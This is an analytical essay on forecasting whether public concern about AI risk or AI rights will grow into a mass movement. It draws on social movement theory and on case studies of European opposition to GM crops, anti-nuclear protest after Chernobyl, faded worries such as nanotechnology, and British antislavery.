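# Forecasting public concern about AI from social movement research

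## What would count as a mass movement about AI

Social movement research is the study of how people come to act together in public for a cause, and why they usually do not. Sociologists, psychologists, political scientists and historians have built it on cases such as the campaign against the slave trade, the US civil rights movement and the protests against nuclear weapons. A few researchers now use it to ask whether public worry about artificial intelligence will grow into a movement of that kind.

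The question covers two causes, AI risk and AI rights. AI risk is harm from AI to people, anything from lost jobs to human extinction. AI rights are moral or legal protections for AI systems for their own sake, which would matter if, for example, such systems could suffer. A person can care about either cause without caring about the other, so each needs its own forecast.

Most research on this question aims to advise activists on strategy. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how societies extend moral concern to new groups, compared past movements to help advocates for farmed animals and, later, for sentient AI. Harris (2021) summarizes the results in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*. Social Change Lab, which researches protest, wants to know what a movement for AI safety would need. *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, from the research group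 AI Impacts, urges other movements to stay bipartisan, because partisanship made environmental laws harder to pass. Academic survey teams have a broader interest. Dreksler, Law and colleagues drew on a database of more than 200 studies from 2014 to 2023 for *What Does the Public Think About AI?* Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* argues that such work matters because the public will use these systems, feel their effects and elect the politicians in charge of them. A forecast has to go beyond advice about what works and estimate the probability that a movement will appear at all.

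### From concern to policy

Concern is the share of people who say in a survey that something worries them. Salience is how high the issue ranks among everything people care about, and pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problem. Mobilization means people acting together in public, by marching, joining organizations, petitioning, boycotting or voting on an issue. In a familiar picture of democratic politics, concern becomes salience, salience brings organizations members and money, organizations mobilize people, and mobilization changes policy.

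Any of the links can fail. The first is more demanding than it seems, because people can easily agree that something is worrying without ranking it above everything else. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Six weeks later, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

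In the 1980s the Dutch psychologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema measured the gap between agreeing with a cause and acting on it by studying a large demonstration against the deployment of cruise missiles in the Netherlands. According to the textbook chapter *Micromobilization*, 74% of the people they sampled opposed the missiles and 4% marched, or about one opponent in eighteen. *The social psychology of protest* (Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) divides participation into four steps. A person has to sympathize with the cause, hear about the event, want to go, and be able to go, and some people drop out at each step. In the Dutch case, knowing others who intended to march also mattered. Theorists describe this dependence on others using a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before a given person will.

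The same pattern appeared under harsher conditions after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes temporarily, and residents then formed a group to stop the plant from restarting. Of the locals who agreed with its goals, 13% took part. According to the textbook, the most common reason the others gave, at 26%, was that they did not know the group existed, which more concern would have done little to change. Another 18% cited family and personal preoccupations, and only 4% denied that the problem was serious.

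There are usually many people who have not marched but might. *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants* (Mercea, Santos and Hoffmann, 2025) analyzed a 2022 survey of 10,347 people in six European countries. About 20% said they had joined a demonstration on any subject in the previous three years, and another 36% said they had not but might. In the United Kingdom, the figures were 12% and 37%. These figures are self-reported, and survey respondents tend to overstate their civic activity.

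Policy can change without mass mobilization. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits AI safety advocates working inside institutions with transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, though the EU later moved to weaken and delay the law. Harris also found weak evidence across several movements that high salience makes legislation harder to pass. And protest sometimes produces salience instead of following from it. Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major British roads, was unpopular, yet Social Change Lab's research credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation.

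So a forecast for one link is not a forecast for the next. The probability that concern leads to policy by this route is a product, with each factor conditional on the earlier links having held:

P(policy | concern) = P(salience) × P(organization) × P(mobilization) × P(policy)

If each factor were one half, their product would be one in sixteen. Even someone certain that worry about AI will stay high would still have to estimate most of the factors.

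The links also require different evidence. Most opinion polls are repeated cross-sections, which ask different people the same question each time. They can show that concern rose by ten points, but not whether a few people changed their minds permanently or many wavered. A panel can show this because it surveys the same people repeatedly, but neither design records who attended protests.

### Four accounts of why movements arise

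The oldest account starts from grievances. The political scientist Ted Gurr argued in 1970 that people rebel because of relative deprivation, the sense that they are getting less than they deserve compared with their own past, another group or a standard of fairness. In 1981 the sociologist Edward Walsh added suddenly imposed grievances, meaning unexpected threats to people's rights or circumstances. In the studies that van Stekelenburg and Klandermans review, the people readiest to protest feel deprived both personally and as members of a group, and feeling indignant about having less predicts action better than just noticing it. A forecaster who accepts this account would watch for layoffs that workers blame on AI, and for whether the workers call them unfair or merely unlucky. Trigger events, which are sudden events that bring an issue to wide attention whether or not they caused harm,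 also matter here. The standing objection to this account is that grievances are far more common than protest.

That objection led John McCarthy and Mayer Zald to argue in 1977 that groups mobilize when they have the money, staff and networks to do so. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 illustrates this. Civil rights organizations had existed for decades but lacked the mass base for widespread protest. In Montgomery, clergy led the movement, church finance committees collected money for it, and regular church meetings became mass meetings. For AI, the most important sign to watch is whether organizations that already have members, such as unions, churches and parents' associations, take up the issue. Budgets and paid organizers also matter, as do the resources of the movement's opponents. Leading the Future, a network of political funding groups that backs candidates with a "pro-AI agenda",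 started in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

Doug McAdam's 1982 account gives the most weight to political opportunity, the idea that movements grow when the political system looks open to their claims. Psychologists study the same thing in individuals as efficacy, the belief that protest can change something. This belief can be modest. Dutch marchers only had to think they would push their government to work against the arms race, not that they would stop the missiles. A forecaster using this account would watch elections, splits over AI inside the governing party, and signs of a policy window, a limited period in which a blocked policy can pass. This is the hardest of the four accounts to forecast with because openings are much easier to recognize afterwards than in advance.

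From 1988 on, David Snow and Robert Benford wrote about framing, the work of building a shared interpretation of who should act, why and how. Campaigners can present the same facts about AI as a story about employers, children or the end of humanity, and the choice affects who responds. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The test measured reactions to messages, which are several steps short of taking part in a movement. The indicator to watch is which description of the problem spreads beyond the people who coined it. Some people who worry about AI would prefer that none of them spread. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues against channelling public attention into an organized constituency, and expects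 such a movement to end up pushing misguided proposals.

Social Change Lab combines most of this in a list of five ingredients. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) applies each of them to AI:

- Grievances exist but are fragmented, and people were at that time more infatuated with AI than afraid of it.
- Trigger events had yet to come. Candidates include an autonomous weapon going disastrously wrong and sudden mass unemployment.
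- Leaders and narratives were missing. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning about the end of humanity made news, and the news moved on.
- Resources were thin next to those of the technology industry.
- Political opportunities were mixed, with regulatory pressure on large technology companies in some countries and heavy lobbying against it.

The essay's most useful claim is that trigger events mostly amplify movements that already exist, as Chernobyl did for opponents of nuclear power. If that is right, the effect of an AI disaster would depend on which organizations were already in place. But the list is incomplete as a forecasting tool, because it doesn't specify how much anger or money is enough and its model movements are ones that took off.

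### Movements for oneself and movements for others

The accounts apply differently to the two causes. People who fear for their jobs or their lives can join a movement against AI risk on their own behalf. A movement for AI rights would be ally-based, meaning led by people other than its intended beneficiaries. *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* (Harris 2021) treats ally leadership as one of the most important features for deciding whether two movements are comparable. It contrasts the anti-abortion movement, led by allies, with the US civil rights movement, led mainly by its beneficiaries.

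A movement for AI rights would lack the usual grievance, because nobody loses a livelihood when an AI system goes unprotected. Its supporters would be motivated instead by moral outrage at a violated principle, which van Stekelenburg and Klandermans associate more with protest that expresses a view than with protest that tries to force a concession. The AI systems that would benefit can't join the movement or vote. In framing the issue, advocates must also first persuade people that there is someone to protect, and *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict?* predicts a period of confusion and disagreement about whether there is.

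Ignoring the distinction between ally-based and beneficiary-led movements can lead to poor predictions. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, claimed in 2019 that successful episodes of civil resistance last three to six months, and the group's handbook cited the suffragettes, the civil rights movement and Indian independence. After three years of on-and-off protest, the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals. One possible explanation, Harris suggests, is that an ally-based movement had taken its precedents from movements led by their own beneficiaries. Harris counts environmentalism as ally-based even though everyone lives in the environment, so the distinction is less clear for AI risk than it first appears. A campaign about layoffs is clearly self-interested, but one about extinction, a danger most people find remote, may behave more like the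 climate movement.

### Base rates and selection on success

If Harris is right, Hallam chose a poor reference class. A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the present one, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that set. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 technologies once worried a majority of the public, and that 4 of those worries became mass movements. The base rate is 10%. Now suppose that 10 of the 40 technologies threatened the protesters themselves, and that 3 of the 4 movements came from this group. The base rate is then 30% for a new worry of that kind, and about 3% for one like the other 30.

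Suppose also that all 4 movements followed a trigger event. A historian who studied only those 4 might conclude that a trigger leads to a movement. But if 16 of the 36 worries that faded also followed a trigger, then only 4 of the 20 worries with a trigger became movements. That is 20%, compared with an overall base rate of 10%. Studying only movements that happened or won is selection on success, and it hides how rare movements are. Surveys taken at demonstrations have a similar defect, as Mercea and colleagues point out, because they include only people who turned up.

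### Measurable outcomes

A mass movement is sustained mobilization by large numbers of people in many places, with organizations that outlast single events. Forecasters need to replace "sustained", "large" and "many" with numbers before the outcome is known. The cutoffs below are one workable choice for a single large country such as the United States, though others would be defensible.

| Outcome | What to count | Cutoff |
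|---|---|---|
| Salience | People who name AI, unprompted, as the country's most important problem | 5% in three consecutive polls |
| One-day turnout | People at demonstrations about AI on one day | 100,000 |
| Places | Towns and cities with a demonstration on the same day | 100 |
| Duration | Time over which the same organizations keep holding national days of protest | 12 months |

The last three together define the movement. Salience needs a separate forecast because an issue can rank high in polls without drawing people to protests. One huge march would meet the turnout cutoff but not the duration cutoff, and local fights over data centers might occur in enough places without ever involving close to 100,000 people. For comparison, a November 2026 rally by PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, drew around 1,000 people, according to *Extinction Rebellion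 Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

A forecaster also has to fix a deadline and decide what counts as being about AI. Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023 for both limits on AI and better wages. The London march that Mills describes combined demands for AI regulation with environmental opposition to data center expansion. A simple rule is to count an event only if the organizers' first demand mentions AI, but this would leave out some protests that AI helped to cause.

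The same cutoffs can be used for AI rights. However, Harris advises advocates for future sentient beings to build a credible, professional movement before they seek broad participation, so AI systems could gain legal protection without mass protests. A low probability that 100,000 people will march for AI rights is therefore weak evidence about whether such protection will become law.

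## Case studies of opposition to earlier technologies

In a comparative case study, researchers examine a few episodes in depth to explain why they ended differently. They first choose episodes that were similar in most other ways, such as those in neighboring countries that faced the same technology. Then they use process tracing, which means putting events in order and checking that each supposed cause came before its effect and left evidence, such as a minister's memo or a canceled order. The hardest part is judging the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the protest or the accident. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually look for a similar place without one.

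Case studies can show how a protest changed a decision, but not how often protests do so. These cases all concern harm to people and their surroundings, so they provide evidence about public concern over AI risk but very little about concern over AI rights.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Scientists first moved genes between organisms in the early 1970s and produced the first genetically modified (GM) plant in 1982. In the mid-1980s most Europeans did not know what the technology was, and Europe had almost no rules on it until 1990. A few groups, including the German Green Party and Britain's Green Alliance, were already lobbying for regulation. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) describes this early activism as often academic. Activists held international conferences and worked out a shared critique, which left them with contacts and arguments to use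 once the public started paying attention. Americans had protested earlier, in the late 1970s, but according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food* those protests died out.

A series of trigger events drew public attention. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably passed to people. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) dates the scare to 1995, when the first human cases appeared. American GM soybeans reached Europe during 1996, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with GM crops. According to the social psychologist George Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (2000), some early headlines about Dolly were proud, but within a day the press was using phrases like "Hitler's dream", and within three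 days it was discussing eugenics and designer babies.

Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece, and from 33% to 53% in Britain. Some accounts give the last figure as 51%, an error that probably comes from Mohorčich, who has 51% in the text but 53% in a table. Gaskell's figures and a 2005 report from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, both support 53%.

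Gaskell's percentages for opposition to GM food leave out about half the people interviewed. The survey asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell counted people as opponents if they said it was risky and answered no to the other three questions. He then calculated percentages only among people whose answers fitted one of three common patterns, whom he called the "decided public". In that group, opposition across the EU rose from 39% to 53%. Among everyone interviewed, it rose from 20% to 24%, while support of all kinds fell from 32% to 21%. Most of the lost support therefore did not turn into firm opposition. A forecaster who saw only the figures for the decided public would think that a majority of Europeans had turned against GM food.

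The timing of the survey also complicates the story about trigger events. Interviewers conducted the 1996 survey in October and November, more than six months after the mad cow announcement, so the announcement's immediate effect was already in the baseline. In Austria and Sweden, where opposition was already high, it rose by only one point. Researchers also disagree about the role of the press. Mohorčich cites earlier work by Gaskell in which public hostility tracked the amount of coverage rather than its tone. Charlie Harrison, who spent 70 to 80 hours on the crop case during a 2023 research fellowship and surveyed six historians, concluded that tone mattered more. If the amount of coverage drives hostility, the large volume of AI news should be turning people against AI even when the stories are favorable.

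Friends of the Earth and other groups had been pressing supermarkets with leaflets and media campaigns. In March 1998 Iceland, a small British chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, said it would stop using GM ingredients in its own products. By spring 1999 almost every major European supermarket chain and food manufacturer had followed. According to Gaskell, British chains did this more to protect their competitive position than because they thought the food was unsafe, but shoppers in his focus groups took the withdrawals as confirmation that they had been right to worry. The sociologist Rachel Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, treats industry structure as a primary reason the movement succeeded. Retailers sat between the seed companies and the public, and could drop GM ingredients at little cost to themselves.

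The campaigners also had allies in office. Green parties joined governing coalitions in France in 1997 and Germany in 1998. From 1997, several countries banned GM crops that the EU had already approved. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals. Five countries were enough to do this because EU rules required broad agreement among national governments.

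Accounts give different dates for the resulting moratorium because no law created it. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the United States, which challenged the moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO), dated it from October 1998. The WTO's summary (2006) reports that the trade panel found a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. The WTO set up the panel in August 2003, so that date doesn't show when approvals restarted. Mohorčich gives both 1998 and 1999 for the start, and 2004 for the end. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium* reports that the EU had taken decisions on ten GM products by the time of the 2006 ruling. A fair summary is that approvals stopped after October 1998, five governments openly refused them from June 1999, and they resumed in 2004, though European farmers still grow almost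 no GM crops.

The United States is the closest thing to a counterfactual, since the same companies sold the same crops there. American opposition rose by zero to eight points from 1995 to 2000, depending on the poll, and farmers kept planting GM crops. They now grow more than 70 million hectares of them, compared with about 0.1 million in Europe. Protest was not the only difference between the two places, which also differed in food scares and in how many governments could refuse the crops. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* attributes the European result to "peculiar circumstances" and calls it a rare achievement in EU policymaking, so it may not be typical.

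Harrison found no demonstration against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups occupied Monsanto's offices in superhero costumes, blocked ships and destroyed test plots, and the number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The campaign fell short of the cutoff for a mass movement, 100,000 people on one day, but it changed policy across Europe. Its success is not evidence that it was right, because scientists broadly agree that approved GM foods are safe to eat.

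The policy also did not follow opinion closely afterwards. Among the decided public, support in Britain recovered from 47% in 1999 to 63% in 2002, while the moratorium was still in force, and fell back to 48% in 2005. In Sweden, support rose from 41% to 58% and then fell to 32% over the same years.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power allows a cleaner comparison because many countries planned reactors at about the same time and for similar reasons. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares the anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. The movements had similar complaints but differed in their tactics and results. Kitschelt attributed these differences to how open each political system was to outside demands and how capable each government was of carrying out its decisions.

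Sweden's political system was open to opponents of nuclear power and its government could carry out its policies, so opponents worked through parties and a referendum and won limits on the nuclear program. The United States was also open, but its government was less able to carry out policy. Activists there used hearings and lawsuits, which led to delay and stalemate. West Germany was relatively closed and had trouble carrying out its plans. Opponents occupied sites and fought plants in court until many of the plants stalled. France was closed and able to carry out its plans, and its movement confronted the state and lost. By 1990 reactors supplied 75% of French electricity, according to Sentience Institute's *Technology Case Studies Update*, while the American share never passed 21%.

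The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl was close to a natural experiment. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted anti-nuclear protests from 1975 to 1989 using one national newspaper each for Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. If a sudden grievance is enough to produce protest, all four countries should have reacted similarly. Germany saw a surge of blockades, sabotage and huge demonstrations, while Switzerland had a few large marches. Participation in France barely changed, and the few Dutch rallies drew a few dozen people each. Official responses also differed. German authorities at Kehl, on the Rhine, told children to keep off the grass and left lettuces in the ground, while French authorities across the bridge in Strasbourg declared very similar lettuces harmless.

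Germany differed because its anti-nuclear movement was already active before the Chernobyl accident. Less than a month earlier, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a planned reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, which the opposition Social Democrats already opposed. After the accident, state governments contradicted federal reassurances about radiation. The Dutch movement had largely demobilized after losing a campaign in 1981. A fight over two new power stations might have revived it, but the government postponed the decision because an election was close, leaving the movement with no immediate decision to oppose.

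One difficulty with this comparison is that Germany and Switzerland, where protest was stronger, also had higher average radiation doses over the first year than France and the Netherlands. Koopmans and Duyvendak answer that nobody could assess the fallout reliably in the first weeks, and that parts of France recorded up to 400 times the normal level. They also point out that a mass demonstration took place at Brokdorf, in a lightly affected part of northern Germany. Their answer is good but doesn't entirely remove the problem.

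The table below shows their longer-run data, which are more surprising. The margin is the percentage who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The Swiss margins come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

| Country | Anti-nuclear margin, 1978 | Anti-nuclear margin, 1987 | Share of the nuclear power planned in 1974 that existed by 1988 | Protest participants per million people, 1975–89 |
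|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | +2 | −3 | 103% | 9,000 |
| Belgium | +12 | +6 | 132% | not counted |
| Switzerland | −2 | +10 | 84% | 24,000 |
| Germany | +11 | +19 | 72% | 26,000 |
| United Kingdom | −32 | +1 | 44% | not counted |
| Netherlands | +26 | +27 | 11% | 15,000 |
| Italy | −24 | +46 | 0% | not counted |
| Denmark | −3 | +49 | 0% | not counted |

In 1978 the French leaned slightly against nuclear power, while Italians and Danes leaned toward it. By 1987 the positions had reversed. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that attitudes followed the success or failure of the anti-nuclear movement. In their account, people who had no hope of stopping the reactors gradually stopped seeing them as a problem, but where governments abandoned nuclear power, the public took this as proof that its critics were right. Italy fits this explanation less well than they suggest. Its plants closed after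 a referendum in November 1987, so a large part of the public must have turned against nuclear power before the policy changed. Causation probably ran in both directions. Even so, a fall in worry about AI could mean either that people feel reassured or that they have given up hope of stopping it.

Protest was highest in Germany and Switzerland, where the movements had won something but not everything. Total failure discourages people, and the Dutch movement lost momentum after its early wins because only harder targets remained. This suggests that protest about AI would peak where governments make partial concessions, but the evidence comes from only four countries. Felix Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* covers 18 wealthy countries before Chernobyl. Public opinion, conflict among elites, political institutions and the viability of the movement's goals all affected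 nuclear programs, but which political opportunities mattered depended on what the movement demanded.

People also credit protest with outcomes it didn't cause. In Britain, problems inside the nuclear industry did more to delay reactors than the protest movement, which was very weak. In the United States, utilities had already canceled many planned nuclear plants before the accident at Three Mile Island.

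### What warning signs lead to

AI Impacts lists twelve events or kinds of event that activists used to argue for controls on a technology or on medical research. It rates each one by the harm it caused and its relevance to what activists wanted changed. Harm was a poor predictor of policy change. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and the theory that it escaped from a laboratory led to some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant policy change. The physical harm from Three Mile Island was too small to measure, but the accident reinforced a tightening of nuclear regulation that had already begun. Dolly, the cloned sheep, harmed nobody and had little relevance to crops.

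High relevance looks more promising, since eight of the twelve have it and all eight led to some response. But the list may be biased toward successful cases. Koopmans and Duyvendak mention several nuclear accidents from the 1950s and 1960s that drew little attention at the time, including major leaks at Britain's Windscale plant, the contamination of a huge area of the Urals and a partial meltdown of an American reactor.

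### How much difference protest made

Harrison also wrote short studies of other technologies that governments or researchers had restrained, and estimated how much protest raised the probability of each outcome. He counted open letters and public advocacy as protest.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain adopted stronger climate targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
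| Harvard halted SCoPEx, an experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe stopped approving GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan turned toward nuclear arms control in the 1980s | 20–40 |
| British researchers canceled SPICE, another sunlight experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany phased out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Countries first banned CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, in the 1970s | 5–25 |
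| Kazakhstan gave up its nuclear weapons in the 1990s | 5–15 |
| The superpowers signed arms treaties after Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoned its nuclear weapons program in the 1960s | 1–15 |
| Governments tightened the international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison spent about two to five hours on each study except the crop case. He acknowledged that he might have missed important history and disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests.

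Harrison first calculated the effect of protest as 100% minus the probability that the outcome would have happened anyway. A reader objected that this treats the outcome as certain once people protested, just because it did happen. Suppose a ban had a 60% chance without protest and a 70% chance with it. Protest added 10 percentage points, but the original formula gives 40. Harrison agreed and redefined the effect as the difference between the two probabilities. That is the right quantity, but both probabilities are guesses about events that happened only once, and a few hours of reading isn't enough to estimate either accurately, so the order of the rows is probably more informative than the numbers.

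Selection on success is a bigger problem for forecasting, since every row is a case in which restraint happened. Harrison picked technologies whose developers had commercial or strategic motives comparable to those behind AI, and whose opponents had comparable fears. He was responding to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who argued in a 2023 book that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press always spread in the end. Harrison replied that even a temporary delay can matter, and that lone inventors and small workshops, rather than large corporations, developed many of those technologies. Both men come close to assuming their answer, because Suleyman's cases are technologies that spread and Harrison's are technologies that somebody stopped. Neither set can therefore be used to estimate the probability that worry about AI will produce a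 movement.

### Worries that faded

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, is probably the closest precedent among the worries that faded. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned of tiny machines that could copy themselves until they had consumed the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". By the early 2000s some advocates predicted an arms race in molecular manufacturing and proposed that a single international body control its development. Some of the same people now work on AI risk.

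No mass movement formed against nanotechnology, and the public never became very worried about it. In the 2005 Eurobarometer survey, 40% of Europeans expected nanotechnology to improve their lives, 5% expected it to make things worse, and 42% didn't know. Self-replicating machines proved far harder to build than the people who predicted them had expected, so the fear never became attached to a particular product or accident. Nanotechnology is therefore a case in which specialists' worry did not spread to the public. Worry about AI has already spread, so the case is a weak guide to the stages that remain.

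General unease about biotechnology grew in Europe during the 1990s and then faded. Between 1991 and 1999, the share of Europeans who expected biotechnology to improve life fell from 50% to 41%, and the share who expected it to make things worse rose from 11% to 23%. By 2005, optimism was back at 52% and pessimism had fallen to about 13%. Opposition to GM food persisted, so concern had narrowed from biotechnology in general to one application.

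Nobody seems to have compiled a dataset of past technology scares that includes the forgotten ones. People in AI safety have asked around for one and not found it. Until one exists, any base rate for movements against new technologies is a guess.

### How American environmentalism became partisan

A movement can also survive but lose half its potential supporters. Republican President Richard Nixon signed the Clean Air Act of 1970, and another Republican, George H. W. Bush, signed its major amendments in 1990. Environmental protection has since become one of the most partisan issues in American politics. Jeffrey Heninger, lead writer of AI Impacts' list of warning signs, finds that American environmentalism is unusually partisan compared with other issues, with environmentalism in other countries and with its own past. He argues that the split was not inevitable. Environmental groups moved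 closer to the Democrats, while industry groups and conservative think tanks worked to turn Republicans against climate policy.

His advice to keep a movement bipartisan seems to conflict with the European cases, in which friendly parties helped a great deal, but the difference may lie in the electoral systems. Where coalitions govern, a small Green party can enter office and bargain for its main demand. In a two-party system, a movement that allies with one party often loses the other's support, and its laws then depend on who won the last election. Partisanship would mainly make an AI movement's demands less likely to become lasting law, so a forecaster should watch for a widening gap between Republicans and Democrats in how they talk about AI. It would not necessarily make a movement less likely, since a party brings members and money.

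### How well the analogy with AI holds

Consumers got almost nothing from the first GM foods, which mainly saved money for farmers. Gaskell calls usefulness their "Achilles heel" and a precondition for public support. Europeans were far more accepting of medical biotechnology. Among the decided public in 1999, 41% thought genetic testing was risky but still wanted to encourage it, compared with 25% for GM food. People who use a chatbot every day may likewise support AI despite its risks, which would make a broad rejection less likely than it was for crops. But people who like using AI can still fear its effects on their jobs, and they could support a halt to training more powerful models without losing the ones they already use. The biotechnology surveys suggest that opposition would focus on particular uses of AI that offer the public little.

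Rivalry between countries is a more serious difference. No government thought its security depended on GM soybeans, but American officials regularly describe AI as a race with China. Harrison's closest parallels are the nuclear weapons cases. Apart from Reagan's change of course, Harrison's estimates for these cases are among the lowest in the table, at no more than 15 points. But governments don't always put strategic interests first. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, despite the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

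Harrison argued in 2023 that the biotechnology industry had outspent the AI industry on lobbying. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Monsanto spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign. Harrison's argument is weaker now that Leading the Future, a well-funded network, backs pro-AI candidates. But the biotechnology companies lost in Europe despite their money, because they depended on retailers who had little reason to defend them.

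AI companies mostly reach their users directly, without an intermediary like the supermarket. Employees may be the closest substitute. In 2018, about 3,000 Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and Google announced it would not renew the contract. In the German drug industry, according to *From Streets to Suites*, protest against biotechnology similarly weakened the technology's supporters inside companies and divided company leaders.

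Visible harm matters less to the growth of opposition than people tend to assume. Opponents of GM crops could not name any victims, and nobody in Germany could see or feel the radiation from Chernobyl. The absence of an AI disaster is therefore weak evidence that no movement against AI will form. In both earlier cases, though, opponents were already organized when the news arrived, which fits the view that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements.

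Opponents of AI have fewer decision-makers to lobby for a veto than opponents of genetically modified crops had in Europe. Five governments could stop crop approvals for all of Europe, and any supermarket could clear its own shelves. Few people outside the AI companies can block the training of a model. A country that bans a model also has trouble keeping it out. When Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that disguises a user's location rose by 400%. Harrison thought that the United States could impose a pause alone because of its control over advanced chips, but a single national decision gives protesters far fewer openings than they had with Europe's many governments and retailers. Local authorities can still refuse permission for data centers, and state legislatures can restrict particular uses. If Kitschelt's description of the United States still applies,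 opponents of AI there should find it fairly easy to get a hearing and to delay individual projects, but much harder to win a national ban.

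## Case studies of movements on behalf of others, and AI rights

A movement for AI rights would be ally-based, meaning that its supporters would be acting on behalf of others. Supporters of the campaigns against GM crops and nuclear power, by contrast, were mostly trying to protect themselves. The closest precedents for an AI rights movement are the movements the Sentience Institute has studied.

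### How the institute chose its cases

The institute's researchers favor ally-based movements because farmed animals and future AI systems are unlikely to lead their own campaigns. They gave low priority to the US civil rights, gay rights and Indian independence movements, which other advocates often use as models. Harris lists nine features that make a past movement more or less comparable to the institute's causes. The table gives seven of them with Harris's examples, and the last column gives a separate judgment about AI rights.

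| Feature | More comparable | Less comparable | AI rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear group of beneficiaries | US civil rights | Anti-globalization | Unclear; it could be a model, a copy or one conversation |
| Leadership | Anti-abortion (allies) | US civil rights (beneficiaries) | Allies, some of whom publish text written by chatbots |
| Date | Anti-death penalty | British antislavery | Current |
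| Power and resources | Fair Trade | Feminism | Very few |
| Likeness of beneficiaries to the public | Wildlife preservation | Feminism | Low, except in language |
| Place of the harmful practice in daily life | Fair Trade | Anti-death penalty | Large, if ordinary use does harm |
| Direction of change | Children's rights | Anti-abortion | Unprecedented |

No past movement fits every row of the table. The anti-abortion movement comes close on leadership, but it wants to restore earlier law. Harris gives British antislavery, which the institute studied first, as an example of a less recent case. Harris calls the selection a subjective weighting of many factors, so two forecasters could choose different reference classes from the same table.

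The researchers rely mostly on secondary sources, because summarizing historians is much quicker than searching archives. As a result, their reports leave open the questions that historians haven't settled. Harris (2019), in *How is SI Research Different from Existing Social Movement Literature*, compared the institute's work with academic studies and became less optimistic that existing history and sociology could separate one cause from another. The institute's reports draw on that literature, and its antislavery study does not assess which of the apparent causes mattered most.

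### British antislavery

British traders began carrying enslaved Africans in 1555. The earliest objectors described in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) are William Edmundson, a Quaker who spoke against slavery in 1676, and Morgan Godwyn, an Anglican clergyman who published a treatise in 1680. For about a century, objectors had almost no organized support. In 1772, the court in *Somerset v. Stewart* ruled that a master could not forcibly take an enslaved man out of England. In May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to abolish the slave trade.

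The committee decided to campaign against the slave trade first and leave slavery itself for later, because abolishing the trade looked easier. Thomas Clarkson traveled the country collecting evidence from sailors and ports, and William Wilberforce led the campaign in Parliament. The potter Josiah Wedgwood produced medallions of a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" Parliament received about a hundred petitions in 1788 and 519 in 1792. The 1792 petitions had around 390,000 signatures, equal to roughly 4% of the population of Great Britain.

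Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people also stopped buying sugar from the West Indies. This gave a role to women, who could not vote and rarely signed the petitions. Harris concludes that the boycott probably built momentum for the campaign in Parliament. The American equivalent, a "free produce" movement that avoided all goods made by slaves, attracted few people. Anthis and Anthis suggest choosing a single product as a symbol and tying the boycott to a political demand, as the British campaigners did.

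The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords postponed the matter. War with revolutionary France began the following year, popular agitation began to look disloyal, and the abolition committee stopped meeting for several years. When the campaign revived, its leaders began with an indirect measure, an 1806 law that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Its supporters presented it largely as a way to weaken Britain's wartime rivals. Parliament abolished the whole British slave trade in 1807.

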